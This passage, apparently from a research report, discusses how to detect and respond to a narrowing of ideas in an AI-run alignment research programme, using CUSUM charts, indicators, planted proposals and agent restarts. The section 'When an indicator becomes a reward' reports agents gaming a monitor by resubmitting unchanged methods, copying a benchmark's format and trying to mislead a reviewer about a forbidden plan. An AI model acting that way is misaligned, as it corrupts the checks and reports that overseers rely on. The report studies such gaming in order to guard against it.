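Here $y_t$ is the month's disagreement minus its usual level, in standard deviations. The allowance $k$ is normally half the change to be detected, and the alarm sounds when $C_t$ passes a threshold $h$. With 100 submissions a month, one standard deviation is 4.6 percentage points, so a fall from 30% to 25% is about 1.1 standard deviations. If $k$ is 0.5, each month at exactly 25% adds about 0.6 to $C_t$, so $C_t$ passes a threshold of 5 in the ninth month.

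A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, compares this method with a simpler chart that signals only when a single value is more than three standard deviations from normal. The table applies the chapter's figures to the programme.

| New level of disagreement | Fall in standard deviations | Average months to an alarm: simple chart | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30% (no change) | 0 | 370 | 465 |
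| 27.7% | 0.5 | 155 | 38 |
| 25.4% | 1 | 44 | 10 |
| 16.3% | 3 | 2.0 | 2.6 |

The CUSUM detects a fall of one standard deviation about four times as fast and gives fewer false alarms, one every 39 years on average. Lowering the threshold from 5 to 4 would cut the delay from ten months to about eight, but false alarms would come every 14 years. Tracking more indicators also makes false alarms more frequent. Ten independent indicators with a threshold of 5 would together produce one about every four years.

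Under monthly drift, disagreement falls gradually, and the CUSUM would raise an alarm after roughly 16 months. That is about nine months sooner than the comparison of fixed periods, but a little over half the variety would already be lost.

Hospitals use a version that updates after every case. Cordier, Prieur and colleagues (2024) built charts for 45 surgeons, set to detect a doubling or halving of serious complications, in *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart*. In the programme, a chart set to detect a fall in the raters' disagreement rate from 30% to 25% would add 0.07 for each submission they agreed on and subtract 0.18 for each one they didn't. Cordier and colleagues also adjusted for each operation's risk. The organizers would need a similar adjustment, because raters agree more easily about some kinds of submission than others.

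Most such charts require a guess about the size of the change. *CGR-CUSUM* (Gomon, Putter and colleagues, 2022) warns that wrong settings can cause false alerts. A chart also can't show whether the data still describe the same population, for example after agents have begun to screen out their weakest submissions. In a simulation by Huang, the share of score variance due to paper quality stayed constant for nine years while a growing number of the weakest papers dropped out, reaching 25% in the last year. An analysis that ignored the missing papers found a steep and highly significant decline in that share.

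### The indicators compared

Entries marked (E) draw on published data. The rest are reasoning or calculations for the programme.

| Indicator | What it measures | Place in the loop | Likely delay | Main false alarm | Ease of gaming | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall rater disagreement | How often verdicts differ | Ratings | 10 months for a five-point fall | New rating scale (E) | Easy if raters confer | Two independent ratings per submission |
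| Disagreement between schools | Whether schools value different work | Ratings | 9–32 months for a halving | Good new evidence | Fairly hard | Scores linked to raters, fixed school labels |
| Topic variety | Range of research questions | Agents' output | Months | Baseline that is too easy (E) | Easy with varied wording (E) | Labelled questions, human proposals |
| Method variety | Range of approaches | Agents' output | Days within one project (E) | Agents that finish early | Easy by combining methods | A family label for each idea |
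| Citation concentration | Which work papers build on | Published papers | Two years or more (E) | More uncited papers (E) | Easy with token references | References, including forum links |
| Spread of reward-model scores | How far scores separate outputs | Reward model | One retraining | Merged scoring criteria (E) | Easy by rescaling | Old reward model, archived set |
| Minority-school researchers | Who can still defend and judge the work | People joining and leaving | Years (E) | Moves to other fields (E) | Hard for people, easy for papers | Yearly survey of named people |
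| Loop gain | How far one pass amplifies a shift | Whole loop | One trial, lasting months | Other influences on raters | Hard | Randomized exposure, retrained agents |

The fastest indicators track the agents' output and the reward model, where data is plentiful, but they provide little evidence of whether experts still hold independent views. Indicators that track people are more informative but slow, because there are so few people to count. Citation concentration is the weakest candidate for an alarm because it is both slow and ambiguous.

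Loop gain could change before any of the other indicators. In principle, the organizers could also infer it from how quickly the programme recovers after a small disturbance. However, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) describes models in which recovery speeds up before a sudden shift, and adds that even a genuine signal doesn't show exactly when the shift will come. The organizers should therefore test the loop directly if recovery slows, but they shouldn't take a fast recovery as reassurance.

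### A panel kept apart

Ordinary monitoring can detect a change in the raters only after it has happened, and it leaves the cause to guesswork. For a direct comparison, the organizers could recruit a reference panel of eight experts, two from each school, who agree not to read AI-produced research. Every month the panel and the ordinary raters would score the same archived proposals. If the two groups' scores agreed at the start but later diverged, exposure to AI-produced research would be a likely cause.

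The nearest precedents in peer review are the two NeurIPS experiments with duplicate committees, which measured how much similar committees differ, but not how exposure changes a committee. A small standing panel would be cheaper than reviewing hundreds of papers twice. Chen and colleagues paid human researchers $150 an hour, so if each rating takes an hour, eight people who each score ten proposals a month would cost $12,000. Each of their agents costs about $4 an hour in model fees, so running five for 48 hours costs $960. The panel would cost about as much each month as twelve such runs, excluding the runs' training hardware.

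The panel's weak point is keeping its members isolated from AI-produced work. Many reviewers at ICML 2026 used AI despite a ban, and panel members could absorb the agents' ideas from colleagues without reading a single AI-produced paper. With two people per school, one person's change of mind could look like a change in the whole school. The panel also asks researchers to ignore a growing part of their own literature, which could damage their careers. Paid one-year terms would limit the harm. When members finish their terms and begin reading AI-produced work, the organizers can compare their ratings before and after for more evidence about the effect of exposure.

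### Planted proposals

The organizers can test how raters treat a minority school by slipping proposals of known quality into the monthly workload. They might choose pairs of old proposals, one from agent foundations and one from iterative alignment, that experts from several schools rated equally highly before the programme began. If raters now mark down only the agent foundations proposals, their standards have shifted against that school. If they mark down both, they have probably become stricter in general.

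This test is fast because it uses scores from a controlled set. With the earlier variances, detecting a one-point drop takes about 19 ratings before and 19 after. Ten planted agent foundations proposals in each period, each scored by two raters, would be enough. At five a month, each period lasts two months, and the matching iterative alignment proposals bring the planted total to 10% of the normal workload. Detecting a half-point drop would take four times as many ratings.

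A variant tests the raters' ability instead of their taste. The organizers plant two versions of a mathematical argument, one sound and one with a serious error, and send them to different raters. If the panel no longer scores the sound version higher, it may have lost the knowledge needed to judge agent foundations. Losing that knowledge is closer to lock-in than a change in preference would be, and counting submissions would not detect it.

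The quality of a planted proposal is harder to establish than whether a proof contains an error, because the schools often disagree about which research directions are promising. Earlier scores show only what experts used to think. Raters may also recognize an old proposal or object to spending their time on a disguised test. The organizers should tell raters in advance that some proposals are tests, pay them for their time and explain the results afterwards. They also need to keep the ratings of planted proposals out of the reward model's training data.

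### Exposing raters at random

Estimating loop gain directly requires an experiment on both halves of the loop. Suppose the organizers randomly divide raters into two groups. One group reads AI-produced papers, 40% of which come from iterative alignment, and the other reads a set in which 90% do. Both groups then score the same archived proposals. If the second group scores the iterative alignment proposals half a point higher than the first does, exposure has changed what raters value.

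The organizers then train one copy of the agents on each group's ratings. The share of iterative alignment in what the two groups read differed by 50 percentage points. If the share in the two copies' output differs by 40 points, the loop gain is $40/50 = 0.8$, and the shift should fade. If it differs by 60 points, the gain is 1.2, and the shift should grow.

The human half of this trial would be imprecise. With 20 ratings before exposure and 20 after, the change in one rater's preference for iterative alignment would have a standard error of about 0.7 points. Thirty raters in each group would give about an 80% chance of detecting the half-point effect, but an estimated gain of 1.0 would have a 95% range of roughly 0.3 to 1.7, before counting uncertainty from training the agents. Narrowing the range to 0.8–1.2 would take nearly 400 raters per group, which in total is more than the roughly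 600 technical researchers counted in *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*. The trial could therefore show that AI-produced research changes experts' judgement, but not whether the gain is above or below 1.

The ICML trial shows that a conference can randomly assign nearly 2,000 willing reviewers to different AI policies, though it varied the use of AI as a tool, not exposure to AI-produced research. Qiu and colleagues suggest randomizing what ordinary chatbot users see with a browser extension that alters chatbot output. They also think companies with their own chatbots are well placed to run such trials. Results from the public might not apply to experts, who have stronger prior views and more evidence.

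An exposure trial could also cause the harm it measures, because it deliberately gives expert raters a slanted selection of research. The raters should consent to this, see the opposite selection afterwards, and stay out of real safety decisions until the trial is over.

### Restarting the agents

Tests on agents are cheaper and raise fewer ethical problems. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) studied agents that spend hours or days improving a solution to one problem. On one task, they ran the same agent eight separate times. A language model judged which solutions took similar approaches, and the resulting map showed five clusters. Each run tended to stay near the cluster it had reached early.

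Cai and colleagues then tried restarting agents partway through. They made four copies of the agent with its files but without its conversation history, let each copy work for a while, and continued with the highest-scoring one. Across 13 research and engineering tasks, this method averaged 0.78 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.47 for one uninterrupted run and 0.54 for the best of four separate runs with the same total budget. In a test on 11 of the tasks, a single run scored 0.45. Erasing the history without making copies raised the score to 0.55, making copies without erasing the history raised it to 0.57, and doing both raised it to 0.71.

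Restarts can also help find the cause of narrowing. If agents return to varied methods after their conversation history is cleared, that history was causing the narrowing. If they don't, the cause may be their files, the literature they read or the model itself. Restarting from an older model can help distinguish between these explanations.

One failed restart is weak evidence that a run is stuck. In a shape-packing task, one of four restarted copies jumped to a new cluster, moving 43 times as far as a typical step, while the other three hardly moved. If each copy has a one-in-four chance of jumping, four copies will all stay put 32% of the time, and ten copies will all stay put about 6% of the time. Most of the full runs cost between $60 and $250, and those on the two largest tasks cost up to $1,000, so ten short restarts are affordable.

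Task difficulty can also cause a false alarm. Cai and colleagues tested a model on a logic problem with adjustable difficulty. Scores varied most between runs when the model was about halfway to the performance of a strong conventional solver, and were similar when the problem was trivial or hopeless. Restarts on a fixed set of tasks could therefore start to give similar results simply because the agents had improved, so the organizers should replace the tasks with new ones.

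A restart is less useful as a cure in alignment research. Cai and colleagues had an automatic score for every task and could keep the best copy. In the programme, a reward model biased toward iterative alignment would select among the copies, and might discard the one that had found something different. Cutting agents off from shared work can also hurt their results. In single runs on sycophancy, Chen and colleagues found that removing the shared forum reduced the gap closed from 23.3% to 17.1%, and removing the literature review reduced it from 29.4% to 20.7%. The organizers could keep a few agents isolated as a check and let the rest share.

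### When an indicator becomes a reward

Once a programme rewards variety, a high variety score no longer shows that the research is varied. Rewarding variety can still make sense. *REI*, for instance, adjusts the training reward by method family to keep a model from settling on a few dominant ones. But a programme that did the same would need another way to check whether its range of methods was shrinking.

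In Chen and colleagues' study, for example, the novelty filter raised the winning method's novelty score by similar amounts on both faults, from 39 to 64 on sycophancy and from 42 to 66 on power seeking, but only the method for power seeking did better in the separate audit.

Agents may also cheat. Chen and colleagues' monitor detected cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, some of which involved more than one kind. In 26, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a luckier score. In ten, it used training data that copied a benchmark's format, and in eight, it tried to mislead the reviewer about a forbidden plan. An agent rewarded for variety could similarly resubmit the same idea until the labeller put it in a rare family.

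Chen and colleagues' defence suggests a way to protect indicators. Their agents optimized for one set of benchmarks and never saw another benchmark. The researchers used the hidden benchmark to choose which leading method to test further, so it was no longer a fully independent check on that method. They used simulated conversations that had played no part in the choice as the independent check.

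The programme could divide its indicators in the same way. It might reward method variety, monitor topic variety and disagreement between schools without rewarding them, and reserve the planted proposals and reference panel for occasional checks. If the organizers keep adjusting the training until an indicator looks healthy, they are optimizing it themselves, so hiding it from the agents isn't enough. After each major change, they should check the result with a measure they didn't use to choose that change.

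### What an alarm should trigger

An alarm should first trigger a check of the data. *The CUSUM chart method as a tool for continuous monitoring* tracks low scores on the Apgar test, a quick assessment of a newborn's condition, at a maternity unit. The unit recorded 27 low scores in a year, ten more than expected, and the chart signalled several times. The study stresses that a signal shows only a change in the rate, and that finding the cause takes further investigation, which should always begin by checking that the data are accurate. For the programme, that means looking for a new form, a changed scale, missing submissions or different raters, and then re-rating the archived set.

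The organizers can act before they know the cause if the action is minor and easy to undo. For example, they can pause retraining of the reward model and agents, which stops new ratings from feeding back into the output. With ten independent indicators and a threshold of 4, false alarms would come about every 17 months, and a one-month pause each time would take up around 6% of the programme's training time. Larger responses, such as moving much of the budget, should wait for a higher threshold or a second line of evidence.

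A pause gives people time but does not restore variety. Raters continue to read the existing output, and the agents keep the preferences they have learned. Someone has to use the pause to examine the dominant school's assumptions, and has to be able to see what is wrong with them. If only members of that school remain, training will probably resume with the same assumptions.

Reserved funds can quickly pay for agent foundations research that the ordinary raters would reject, if experienced researchers are available. If everyone has left, the money may go to newcomers with nobody to train them, or to agents that imitate the school's old papers. The funders would also need someone to tell good proposals from bad ones. It is therefore better to spend part of the reserve on keeping a few researchers in the field before an alarm than to save all of it.

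Restoring an old reward model brings back the preferences of its original raters, including those who have since left, which could undo a recent tilt. But the old model may score unfamiliar work badly, and it can't explain a low score or respond to a new argument. Without a living expert from the minority school, the organizers wouldn't know whether its scores preserved a neglected idea or an outdated objection. They should archive the individual ratings and written reasons along with the model, so that a later expert can question them.

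All three responses depend on people who may leave while the organizers are still collecting data. If each of the two agent foundations raters has a 20% chance of leaving in any year, and nobody replaces them, there is about a 7% chance that both will have left by month 16, when the CUSUM would raise the alarm under monthly drift. The chance rises to about 14% by month 25, the end of the second fixed comparison.

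Ecologists face the same problem. Biggs, Carpenter and Brock (2009), in *Turning back from the brink*, found that their indicators rose strongly only after a sudden ecological shift had begun, often too late to stop it. They recommend identifying critical levels of the indicators instead of waiting for the indicators to change, and building institutions that can respond faster.

The number of qualified raters would suit a critical level because the organizers can count it without statistical delay. With two raters and no replacements, there is a 24% chance that the programme will have nobody left to judge agent foundations after three years. With four, the chance falls to 6%. The organizers could require at least four qualified raters for every school and pause retraining whenever a vacancy lasts more than three months.
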